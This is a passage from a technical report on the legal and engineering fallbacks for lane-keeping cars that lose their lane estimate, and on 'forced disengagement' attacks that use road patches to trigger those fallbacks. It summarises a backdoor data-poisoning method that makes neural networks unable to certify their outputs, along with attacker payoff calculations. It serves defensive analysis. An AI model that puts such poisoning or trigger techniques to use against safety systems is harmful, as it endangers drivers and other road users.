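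If all the conditions must be met at the same time, this protection starts only once the tyre is on the lane marking, and a car that has lost its lane estimate may be unable to locate that marking. The car could use the calculated limit on its dead-reckoning error to work out when it might be crossing, but Regulation 171 does not require that.

The general duty of controllability requires that the driver be able to intervene safely, whatever the system does at a boundary or after a failure. The manufacturer must account for the driver's potential reaction time. UNECE gives no figure for that time, but it lists possible strategies, such as limiting how hard the system can steer.

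Regulation 171 limits normal steering, but not tightly enough to protect against a patch. It usually caps sideways acceleration at 3 m/s², and it limits the average rate of increase over half a second to 5 m/s³. A misled car steering at these limits from the middle of a straight motorway lane would use up its 0.735 m margin in about 1 second, roughly as fast as OpenPilot left its lane in the attacks by Sato and colleagues.

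A tighter limit has its own cost. Suppose the margin should last for 2.14 seconds, the average takeover time at Level 2. With constant sideways acceleration a, the car moves ½at² to the side, so

a = 2 × 0.735 / 2.14² ≈ 0.32 m/s².

But at 108 km/h a car needs 0.9 m/s² of lateral acceleration to follow a bend with a radius of 1,000 m. A fixed cap low enough to give the average driver time to react would stop the car from following ordinary motorway bends. The cap would have to depend on the road's actual curvature, and the car would need a trustworthy source for that curvature.

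Separate paragraphs cover failures, meaning electrical faults and problems such as a blocked or misaligned sensor. The system must reduce its assistance gradually if it can do so safely. It must then switch off and show at least a visual warning if the failure affects the whole system.

These paragraphs do not clearly prevent what NHTSA found in the Tesla crash files, where the cruise control stayed on with nobody steering. UNECE describes a system that temporarily controls only speed as having dropped from Level 2 to Level 1, which suggests that this is allowed. The controllability requirement should discourage it, but how strongly depends on the authority that assesses the car.

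### Warnings for a driver who is not watching

Regulation 171 sets time limits for warning an inattentive driver. The table gives the latest time for each step at speeds above 10 km/h, counted from when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel. The later times in the last column apply when the system can confirm that a driver with no hands on the wheel is still watching the road.

| Step | After looking away | After letting go of the wheel |
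|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s |
| More insistent request | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Instruction to take control at once | 13 s | No separate limit |
| Car begins an automatic stop | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

A car doing 108 km/h covers 540 m in 18 seconds and 900 m in 30. Manufacturers may design a system to act sooner, and it may skip steps or start at any of them.

The warning timings assume that the car can steer while it waits. If the lane estimate fails 4 seconds after the driver looks away, no warning about the driver's inattention is due yet, and a car steering by dead reckoning would reach the lane line before the deadlines for the stronger warnings. A designer should not rely on the normal warning sequence in this case. The closest thing at Level 2 to a takeover request is the instruction to take control at once, which Regulation 171 calls a direct control alert.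 It must combine a visual warning with a sound or vibration. The boundary paragraphs do not require the car to give this alert when it loses the lane, but a manufacturer may choose to have it do so.

The car also makes the automatic stop in response to the driver, not the road. If it offers lane changes that the driver confirms or the system starts, it must be able to change lanes during the stop on a motorway, and must try to reach a slower or emergency lane where this is possible and safe. Regulation 171 sets no general deceleration limit and requires only that braking stay manageable for the driver and surrounding traffic, unless harder braking is needed for safety.

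### Hands-off driving in the later versions

The original version of Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, does not allow sustained hands-free driving. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the car must within 10 seconds ask them to hold it again. The paragraphs reserved for hands-off systems are empty.

Two later versions, the 01 and 02 series of amendments, extend what a Level 2 system may do. The 02 series covers manoeuvres that the system starts away from motorways or while it is withholding requests to hold the wheel. This wording suggests that the 01 series already allowed system-initiated manoeuvres on motorways and some hands-free driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026), the committee that votes on these rules adopted the 02 series in June 2026.

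The 02 series also strengthens driver monitoring and warnings, adds controllability requirements for complex situations, and obliges manufacturers to report safety-critical events. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but thought the extensions for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring Level 2 systems too close to automated driving.

His objection matters when a car loses the lane. A hands-free driver already has to reach for the wheel. If the system has just started a lane change the driver did not ask for, the driver must also work out which lane the car was heading for. Better monitoring can establish that the driver is looking at the road, but it does not shorten either step. The reporting duty may eventually supply the evidence China asked for.

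### Level 3: at least ten seconds of steering

Regulation 157 is much more specific. It lists missing lane markings as an example of an unplanned event, a situation that the car cannot know about in advance but that is very likely to happen at some point. The car must respond in this order:

1. It issues a takeover request as soon as it detects the event. The request must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration.
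2. It keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the road.
3. After at most 4 seconds, it makes the request more insistent and adds a vibration or similar physical warning.
4. If the driver has not taken over, it begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request.
5. It brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4.0 m/s².

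This is essentially the full sequence of hold, alert, slow and stop. The 10 seconds match the time that is adequate for a distracted driver, according to one review of driver experiments.

The hold in the earlier example lasts 4.0 seconds, or 6.1 with hard braking from the start, well short of the 10 seconds. The car also has to keep steering after that, until it stops. At a constant 108 km/h, it covers 300 m during the 10-second wait and then needs another 7.5 seconds to stop. If the camera outage lasts the whole time, the car has to steer without its camera for more than 17 seconds. In practice, Regulation 157 therefore requires a second source of information about the lane, though not explicitly.

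Under Regulation 157, a car that stops without changing lanes must stay in its lane or, if the markings are not visible, follow "an appropriate trajectory" that takes account of surrounding traffic and road infrastructure. This suggests that the car could follow the vehicle ahead or keep a steady distance from a crash barrier. There will often be a barrier to follow, because the regulation applies only to roads with a physical separation between directions of travel. On a dirty road patch, however, the real lane lines may still be visible while the car misreads them. The exception for invisible markings then does not strictly apply, and the car must find its actual lane.

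The version that British officials assessed limited cars to 60 km/h. The newer version allows up to 130 km/h, but only cars that can change lanes during a minimal-risk manoeuvre may exceed 60 km/h. Such a car needs sensors to the front, sides and rear. The regulators accept faster driving only if the car has a better place to stop than its own lane, which fits the evidence on rear-end collisions.

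Regulation 157 also treats the handover more carefully. During a takeover request, the system may switch off only if the driver is holding the wheel and is either overriding the system or paying attention. The threshold for overriding the system by steering must be set to prevent accidental overrides. Once the system is off, the car may not automatically switch to another function that keeps steering it or controlling its speed. These rules address the accidental overrides in the Tesla crashes, but they apply only to Level 3 cars.

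### A request that the car cannot withdraw

Under Regulation 157, a takeover request ends only when the system switches off or a minimal-risk manoeuvre begins. The manoeuvre ends only when the system switches off or the car has stopped. Under these two rules, the car cannot cancel the request or the manoeuvre on the grounds that it has regained its view of the lane.

Suppose the car at 108 km/h has Level 3 automation and asks the driver to take over after five bad frames. It crosses the 36 m patch using its second source and has a clean view again 2.5 seconds after the first bad frame. If the driver does not respond, the car must still stop, even though it can see the lane clearly. At constant speed, it would begin stopping no earlier than about 230 m past the far edge of the patch and come to rest more than 100 m after that. It may not move off again without the driver, who must also restart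 the car before using the system again.

But a driver who ignores a takeover request for 10 seconds may be asleep or ill, which is one reason not to let the car cancel the stop. Another is that a car that kept cancelling its requests would teach drivers to ignore them. Requiring a restart also prevents the car from setting off again by itself while the driver is unresponsive. Regulators appear to have accepted some unnecessary stops in exchange.

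This makes the first second of a hold very important in a Level 3 car. The manufacturer must declare which situations trigger a takeover request, so it could count a brief loss of the camera's lane estimate as normal operation if the car can still stay in its lane. A car with a good second source of lane position could then cross a short stretch where the camera's estimate is missing without involving the driver. If the car had only a hold, it would have to request a takeover soon, because any delay would take away response time that the hold could not make up.

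### The 2026 regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted Regulation 185, a broader regulation on automated driving systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the agreement six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them do.

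GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the draft relies less than Regulation 157 on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough. Regulation 157 gives a lane-keeping car a sequence to follow when it loses the lane, whereas under the draft the manufacturer would have to argue that the car's response is adequate.

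GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment proposed in May 2026. An annex to the amendment calls the fallback a "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" and sets the deceleration at 4 m/s², the same figure as in Regulation 157. The amendment concerns a parallel text for countries outside the UN approval system. Another GlobalAutoRegs summary mentions a description of how a system responds to failures, which may include fallback operation, redundancy and diverse systems.

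Some of the fallback duties are still unsettled. The regulation distinguishes two classes of automated feature, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the experts removed an explanation of how the two classes' fallbacks differ because they had not fully explored the difference. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council for cases with too little time for a handover. The system would then have to fall back by itself instead of starting a handover, and this would apply to a car 1.33 seconds from a patch.

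China published its own mandatory standard on the same day as the UN notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard requires a minimal-risk manoeuvre if a Level 3 user fails to take over, and applies to new models from July 2027 and to all models a year later.

### Boundary, event or failure

None of these regulations mentions certificates or patch detectors, so a manufacturer and an approval authority would have to decide how to classify an abstention legally. That decision affects how soon the car may stop and whether it can resume by itself.

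| Legal reading | What the car must or may do | After a short patch |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary (Regulation 171) | Go into stand-by, notify the driver at once, end support controllably | Support can return if the car avoids rapid switching |
| Failure of the whole system (Regulation 171) | Reduce support gradually, warn the driver, switch off | The driver must switch the system on again |
| Unplanned event (Regulation 157) | Issue a takeover request, keep driving for at least 10 s, then stop | The request stands |
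| Ordinary failure (Regulation 157) | Same as for an unplanned event | The request stands |
| Severe failure (Regulation 157) | May begin to stop immediately and brake harder than 4.0 m/s² | Once begun, the stop continues unless the driver switches the system off |

For a Level 2 car, a system boundary is the best fit because the camera and software work as designed but cannot handle the road surface. It is also easy to measure whether the certificate holds, as the definition of a boundary requires.

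For a Level 3 car, the choice between the two readings is less clear. A patch is not "very likely" to happen, but worn and missing markings are, and the car often cannot tell a patch from either. However, the United Nations gives the loss of data needed to calculate the car's path as an example of an ordinary failure, and an abstention causes that loss. The two readings lead to nearly the same duties.

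Missing certificates are far too common for abstention to count as a severe failure, although treating it as one would solve the timing problem by letting the car brake before the hold ran out. A severe failure must be very improbable, about as improbable as a fault in an essential electronic control unit. Even the failure of a single sensor counts as severe only when something else also threatens safe operation. A manufacturer might reasonably declare a severe failure when both the camera and the second source have become untrustworthy, since that should be rare if they fail in different ways.

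A failed certificate for one frame should probably have no legal status. Treating it as an event would trigger takeover requests that a Level 3 car could not withdraw. It makes more sense for the legal duties to begin when the car can no longer show that it will stay in its lane. The manufacturer would then have to use measured error rates to justify the length of the filter and the hold.

### Cybersecurity rules and painted roads

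UN Regulation 155, the cybersecurity rule for vehicles, probably does not directly cover deliberate road patches, even though they are attacks. The regulation addresses threats to a car's electronic components, such as altered software or forged messages. A road patch involves neither, because the camera records the road as it is and the network misreads the image. A manufacturer could still include patches when it assesses the risks to its cars.

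The tampering clauses in the other two regulations are no broader. Regulation 171 requires measures against unauthorised changes to the system's software and hardware, and Regulation 157 requires measures against tampering with the system. A patch on the road does not alter the system, so manufacturers have no clear duty to test their cars against one. But an approved car that detects it has lost the lane must respond the same way whether the cause is a patch, a shadow or worn paint.

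## Forced disengagement: attacks that aim to trigger the fallback

In a forced disengagement attack, the attacker tries to make the car's perception system abstain, so that the car holds its course, hands over to the driver or stops. The attacker does not try to steer the car. If a car must respond in the same way every time it loses the lane, anyone who can make it lose the lane can choose where it does so.

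### Why this is easier than steering the car

To steer a car out of its lane, an attacker has to shift the lane estimate in a chosen direction and keep it shifted for many frames while the car moves. If the car has a defence, the patch must also avoid triggering it. An attacker who wants an abstention only has to make the estimate uncertain. With Demasked Smoothing, for example, a pixel loses its certificate if the prediction from even one masked copy of the image differs from the rest. Shadows and worn paint can already cause abstentions, which suggests that the attacker may not need to know much about the network.

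A sound guarantee does not prevent forced disengagement. Under certified detection, a patch may set off the alarm without changing the output, and the guarantee still holds. Certified recovery makes the attack harder because the output stays correct. But the attacker can still succeed if the car abstains whenever it cannot certify its output, even when that output is correct.

A persistence filter does not help much either, because a mark on the road stays in view for longer than the filter waits.

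No one appears to have tested forced disengagement on a lane-keeping car that has a certificate or a patch detector. The closest evidence comes from image classifiers and from a simulated attack on radio messages.

### What abstention costs the whole system

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, treat abstention as the attacker's goal. They consider a classifier that checks at runtime whether each answer has a certificate and passes uncertified cases to a fallback. They argue that such a system loses one of two things when it abstains.

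It loses integrity if the fallback still gives an answer, but a worse one. With an abstention rate a, the average quality of the system is

u_total = (1 − a) × u_model + a × u_fallback.

Suppose the network's answers are worth 1 and the fallback's are worth 0.2. If the network abstains 1% of the time, the average is 0.992, and hardly anyone would notice the poor fallback. If an attacker raises the abstention rate to 90%, the average drops to 0.28.

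The system loses availability if the fallback gives no answer or needs scarce resources, such as a person's time. The average cost is then

c_total = c_model + a × c_fallback.

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a human decision takes roughly 1,000 times as long as an automated one. If the network takes 1 unit of time on every input and a person takes 1,000 more whenever it abstains, raising the abstention rate from 1% to 90% raises the average time from 11 units to 901. In a lane-keeping car, a hold gives up some integrity, while a stop or a handover gives up availability.

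They then built two attacks that raise the rate. Both use a backdoor, a hidden reaction that a network learns during training and shows only when a particular trigger appears in the image. The trigger was a small white square in the corner. In the attack that needs less access, the attacker adds images to the training data, equal to 1% of the original set, each with the trigger and a random label. The network cannot learn a stable answer for images with the trigger, so its answers to them become too uncertain to certify.

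On handwritten digits, this reduced the certified share of triggered images from 92.3% to 15.7% in one network, while the share for ordinary images hardly changed. On German traffic signs, the share fell from 83% to 41% in a network trained specifically for certification. Lorenz and colleagues summarise their results as a loss of up to 95 percentage points from 1% poisoned data, but their tables show that loss in an experiment where the attacker controlled the whole training procedure. With poisoned data alone, the largest loss was 77 points in the main experiments and about 85 in a separate run.

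Lorenz and colleagues tried three defences, and none was good enough. Removing the least active three-quarters of the neurons in one layer restored certificates to only 38% of triggered images, whereas 91% of ordinary images had them. The other two defences look for signs that images are being pulled towards one wrong label, as in a conventional backdoor, but random labels leave no such signs. The researchers conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, not just the occasional difficult case that tests on clean data would suggest.

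Their percentages do not transfer to a road patch, which acts at run time on a network that nobody has tampered with. The attacks require tampering with the network or its training data, and the certificates cover tiny changes to every pixel of a small picture. But the conclusion about the fallback does not depend on how the attacker causes the abstention. A hold of about 4 seconds clearly cannot handle every forced abstention. A driver can, but then loses the use of the feature. Any number of cars can stop, but the traffic behind then has to deal with them.

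### A flood that cuts cars off from traffic lights

A traffic simulation shows what may happen after an attack of this kind. In *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact*, Bello, Comert and colleagues (2026) modelled a street in South Carolina where automated cars rely on radio messages to learn when the lights will change. An attacker parked at a junction transmits 1,000 junk packets a second, more than the 600 that a car's receiver can process. This stops the real messages from getting through, but the attacker sends no false information about the lights.

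A car that has received no valid message for half a second takes another second to switch to its fallback. Under one policy, it brakes at 3 m/s² and waits before the stop line until messages return. Under the other, it keeps driving using its own sensors, which in this model cannot detect a red light. The researchers varied the share of automated cars from 10% to 90% and gave the human drivers one of four temperaments, from cautious to aggressive. They completed 954 runs and compared each attacked run with a matching one without an attack.

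| Change caused by the attack | Cars stop | Cars drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Automated cars running red lights | +12% (could be chance) | +68% |
| Near misses between crossing vehicles | −22% | −3% (could be chance) |
| Share of critical rear-end conflicts | −2.7 points | −3.1 points |
| Hard braking | +18% (borderline) | +16% (could be chance) |

Stopping was clearly better at preventing cars from running red lights. Bello and colleagues attribute the drop in rear-end conflicts under attack to shorter queues, since cars that no longer stop at the lights do not queue there. That makes sense for the cars that drove on, but it does not obviously explain the similar drop among cars whose fallback was to stop.

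Even without an attack, critical rear-end conflicts were 18 times as common among aggressive human drivers as among cautious ones, and hard braking was 13 times as common. Aggressive driving clearly made the attack's effects worse in only one respect. When the automated cars kept driving, the attack caused almost no additional hard braking among cautious drivers but about 8 more episodes per 1,000 vehicle-seconds among aggressive ones, who follow too closely to leave room for a surprise. A manufacturer that tests its fallback only among cautious drivers would miss this increase.

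The simulation also suggests that the extent of an outage matters more than its cause. With no attacker, the share of messages that arrived fell from 61% to 26% as automated cars became more common and crowded the radio channel. The flood lowered it to about 18%. How often cars ran red lights depended on how many messages arrived, whatever had blocked the rest. By analogy, an attack that triggers the fallback might do most of its damage on well-marked roads and add little where worn paint already makes cars abstain.

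Bello and colleagues caution that their radio model needs checking in the field and that their drivers are simulated using sets of parameters. The stopping result also has limits when applied to lane keeping, because drivers expect cars to stop at traffic lights, whereas a stop in a motorway lane is dangerous largely because other drivers don't expect it.

### How drivers respond to repeated and false requests

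People who hear repeated false alarms may stop responding to real ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. An attacker could exploit this effect, but simulator experiments have found less of it than one might fear.

Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, tested 59 students who played Tetris while a simulated Level 3 car drove them through eight events. The car handled every event correctly for one group, issued four false takeover requests for another, and missed four real hazards for the third. The students rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds, and the ratings averaged 7.97 with no errors, 7.70 with false requests and 5.60 with missed hazards. The difference between false requests and no errors could be chance, but missed hazards clearly reduced trust.

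Response times show the same pattern. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, had 60 people each make six 18-minute drives with an event about once a minute. In the least reliable drives, the car got 6 of the 15 events wrong. After a false request, drivers took control 0.14 seconds faster the next time, which could be chance. After a missed hazard, they took control 0.41 seconds slower. But in both experiments, participants knew beforehand what kinds of error to expect.

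False takeover requests seem to change what people look at. In an experiment by DEKRA (2024), a German vehicle-inspection organisation, and Dresden University of Technology, 49 people rode round a test track in what they believed was a Level 3 car. A safety driver in the passenger seat was actually steering it with a joystick. After a takeover request with no apparent reason, people spent about 44% of their time watching the road and the controls, compared with 35% before. A request explained as a sensor fault had much the same effect, and trust did not differ significantly between the two groups.

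A few minutes later the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without a warning. Despite the extra attention, 40 people reacted too late or not at all. Another six took over late but just managed to keep the car from leaving its lane completely. A forced disengagement may therefore make drivers more watchful without preparing them for a later silent failure.

A wrong explanation may do more harm than an unnecessary request. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) had a dashboard robot explain each takeover request to 30 drivers. Drivers took 2.45 seconds to take over when a third of the robot's information was wrong, and 1.54 seconds when all of it was right. They also complied less often with a version of the robot that gave reasons only on request. Taylor and colleagues think drivers spent the extra time checking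 the robot's claims against the road. A road patch could cause the same kind of wrong explanation if the car announces that lane markings are missing while the driver can see them.

Trust can also recover. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, made a simulated car swerve strongly for about 20 seconds at a time. Their 40 drivers immediately trusted it less, but their trust returned fully during the experiment. They also monitored the car more closely only until the failure ended. *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* studied drivers on public roads and found no significant change in how much they watched the road over four take-over requests in one drive. It doesn't show what would happen over several days.

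The main gap in this evidence is that someone who passes the same trigger on the way to work every day might react very differently from a student who gets eight requests in an hour. In the experiments, a false request is also one the driver can safely ignore. But in a forced disengagement, the car has lost its lane estimate, so a driver who sees an ordinary road and dismisses the request is in danger.

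There is even less evidence on whether people would keep the system switched on. Chen and Liu cite work by de Visser and Parasuraman in which people doing high-risk tasks often abandoned automation that was less than 60% reliable. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) lists lack of trust among drivers' reasons for switching automation off, and notes that they then lose any safety benefit it has. Lower trust may have one advantage, since people who trust automation more take longer to take over, according to earlier research cited in *Do you trust me?*.

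Telling the driver about a suspected attack might prompt them to respond, but they might not steer well. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) showed 38 drivers a ransomware message on the car's screen. The drivers took over more often after this message than after a failure that the car did not announce, but in both cases they steered less well than the automation had.

### When triggers recur along a road

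The damage from repeated triggers depends on the fallback. A hold by dead reckoning works fairly well, because a clean view between two triggers gives the car a new lane estimate, and the next hold is timed from there. The car does not have to return to the middle of the lane before the next trigger, because it can use the new estimate to do so during the hold. A hold with frozen steering cannot make this correction, so each hold starts wherever the last one left the car.

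However, the gaps between outages must be long enough for the car to trust its view again. Otherwise, two outages of 2.5 seconds become one of 5 seconds, a second longer than dead reckoning lasts at 108 km/h. Repeated holds also hide the problem from the driver. A car could spend half its time steering by dead reckoning without alerting the driver, so it would make sense to limit the number of holds per minute as well as the length of each.

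A car that slows at each trigger and speeds up again makes the drivers behind it brake every time. It would do better to stay at the lower speed until it has had a clean view for a while. Driving 10 km at 72 km/h instead of 108 adds less than three minutes, though faster traffic then has to slow down or overtake.

After a handover, later triggers have no effect until the driver switches the system back on. Each time the driver does so, they risk responding too late to another request. By the earlier estimate, about 8% of Level 2 drivers who expect a request would respond too late on a 96 m patch. If each response were independent, a driver who received ten such requests would have a 57% chance of being late at least once. Practice would probably reduce that chance.

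If the fallback is to stop, a single trigger is enough to stop a car, and the same trigger can stop other cars that pass it. If 1,500 cars an hour use a lane and 1% of them have a system that stops whenever it abstains, the trigger would stop 15 cars an hour.

The 10-second wait for Level 3 cars under Regulation 157 prevents most of these stops if drivers respond to the request. Based on the takeover times used earlier, about 0.2% of Level 3 drivers would fail to respond within 10 seconds, or about 1% if the request surprised them. Real drivers may be less dependable. DEKRA reports that four of its 49 participants (8%) did not try to take over after what was apparently a clear request.

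### An attacker who chooses

The probability of an attack depends partly on the fallback, because an attacker can see how cars respond and place a trigger only where that response would serve the attacker's purpose. The earlier example of Chow's rule assumed a fixed attack probability.

The following table illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose 100 equipped cars pass before someone clears the site, and the attacker values harm to each car at the amount shown. A trigger costs 500 to make and place, while a patch that steers cars costs 5,000 because it takes more skill. The cars have an alarm that catches every steering patch. If the cars do not respond to it, a trigger does no harm and a steering patch does 1,000 of harm per car. If they do respond, the harm comes from the fallback, whichever patch set off the alarm.

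| Response to the alarm | Harm per car | Attacker's gain from a trigger | Attacker's gain from a steering patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0 or 1,000 | −500 | +95,000 |
| Hold, then resume | 1 | −400 | −4,900 |
| Ask the driver to take over | 10 | +500 | −4,000 |
| Stop in the lane | 200 | +19,500 | +15,000 |

A car that ignores its alarm rewards steering patches. A car that stops removes most of that reward but makes triggers very attractive, since they are cheap and do the same harm as a steering patch. Only the hold makes both attacks a loss. In general, a trigger is worthwhile when

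n × h > k,

where n is the number of cars affected, h the harm to each and k the attacker's cost. With these numbers, a fallback invites triggering once its harm exceeds 5 per car.

The hold scores this well only under the table's assumption that it always lasts until the car has passed the patch. If it ends sooner, the harm depends on what the car does next. A takeover request can also end in a stop if the driver does not respond. If 8% of drivers did not respond, the average harm in the takeover row would rise from 10 to 26 and the attacker's gain from 500 to 2,100.

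The model also assumes that the attacker weighs the benefits of an attack against its downsides. Someone who enjoys watching a car stop, or wants automated cars off a particular street, may be satisfied with a single stop. A mild fallback still limits what that person can achieve, even if it does not deter them.

### Grading the response and delaying the return

A graded response starts with the mildest fallback and escalates only if the outage continues. The car would hold, then ask the driver to watch the road, then request a takeover, and slow or stop only if nobody responded. A brief trigger would cause no more than a hold, and an attacker would have to spoil a longer stretch of road to trigger a stronger response.

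Every second the car spends on a mild step shortens the hold, and a driver who is slow to respond may need all of it. A car that relies only on a hold therefore has little time for graded steps. More steps also give the driver more messages to learn and more chances to misunderstand who is steering.

Delayed reactivation keeps the system off for a while after an abstention, which would also help a Level 2 car comply with the rule against rapid switching. A one-minute delay allows at most 60 disengagements an hour, and a ten-minute delay allows at most six. But the delay also means that each trigger keeps the system off for longer. If a car travelling at 108 km/h meets a trigger every 5 km, lane keeping is off for 36% of the distance with a one-minute delay and 90% with a ten-minute delay.

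A reasonable compromise would be a short delay before lane keeping resumes, which grows only when abstentions recur. A driver who meets one shadow would lose lane keeping only briefly, and the system would not keep switching on and off along a road full of triggers. An attacker could still keep it off on that road, but the driver's task would at least stay the same.

### A second source for the lane

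Lorenz and colleagues demand that the fallback handle the full workload, and a second lane source comes closest to doing so. Several sources could fill this role, and each can fail in its own way.

A detailed map, combined with an accurate position, gives the shape of the lane however the road surface looks, so paint on the road cannot change it. But the position has to be accurate to a few tens of centimetres to fit within the motorway margin, and someone has to keep the map up to date. Roadworks that move the lanes would make the map wrong in the same places where the old markings are likely to confuse the camera.

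Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so it can detect barriers and kerbs, which a flat patch cannot imitate. It can also detect lane paint by how brightly it reflects, although a patch might interfere with that. Lidar raises the price of the car. A barrier also helps locate the lane only if the car knows how far it is from the lane.

The vehicle ahead is the easiest guide to use, since many cars already track it. But it may change lanes, take an exit, or run the same software and make the same mistake. Errors in measuring its direction also cause larger position errors at longer distances. At 60 m, a 1° error puts the vehicle about 1 m to the side of its true position, which is more than the whole margin.

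How easily an attacker can force the car to abstain depends on how it combines its sources, as well as on their quality. If the car abstains whenever the camera and the second source disagree, the attacker only has to spoil one of them, so the extra sensor makes the attack easier. If the car instead switches to the second source when the camera loses its certificate, the attacker has to spoil both. But the designer then has to trust the second source to steer alone, which requires far more evidence than using it as a check.

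### Clearing the site and limiting forced abstentions

Cars could report where they abstain. Several reports from one spot would justify warning approaching cars and sending someone to inspect the road. These steps would reduce n, the number of cars affected. In the payoff example, clearing the site after 40 cars instead of 100 turns the attacker's gain from takeover requests into a loss of 100. If cars stop in their lane, the attacker still gains 7,500, so quick clearing does not make up for a severe fallback.

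With 15 equipped cars an hour, three reports would take about 12 minutes to collect. A crew might then need hours to arrive, but warnings could reach other cars much sooner. However, the reports reveal where people drive, and someone has to pay for the network and the crew. The reporting system also gives attackers another target. An attacker who can forge reports could slow cars down without touching the road, and one who can flood the radio channel, as in the simulation by Bello and colleagues, could stop the warnings from arriving.

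Lorenz and colleagues suggest a more ambitious remedy, a guaranteed upper limit on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. They leave it to future work, and no such guarantee appears to exist for lane estimates.

A strict version would be very demanding. The designer would have to prove that no patch within a stated size can set off the alarm on a given road. If the car also has certified detection, no such patch can change the output without setting off the alarm. Together, these guarantees mean that no such patch can change the output at all, which is certified recovery. The designer would have to accept the drawbacks described earlier, including much lower accuracy on clean roads. The proof would also not cover a patch large enough to hide the lane, since a car that cannot see the lane should abstain.

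It may be more practical to limit the consequences of an abstention. If the certificate never fails more than 40 m before a patch, and dead reckoning keeps the car within 80% of its margin for 3.4 seconds at 108 km/h, then a patch up to about 60 m long can force nothing worse than a hold. This argument relies on measured sensor errors, not on a proof about a neural network. It also assumes that the last trusted estimate covers the whole patch. If the estimate ends where the patch begins and the road may then bend with a radius of 1,000 m, the limit falls to about 23 m.
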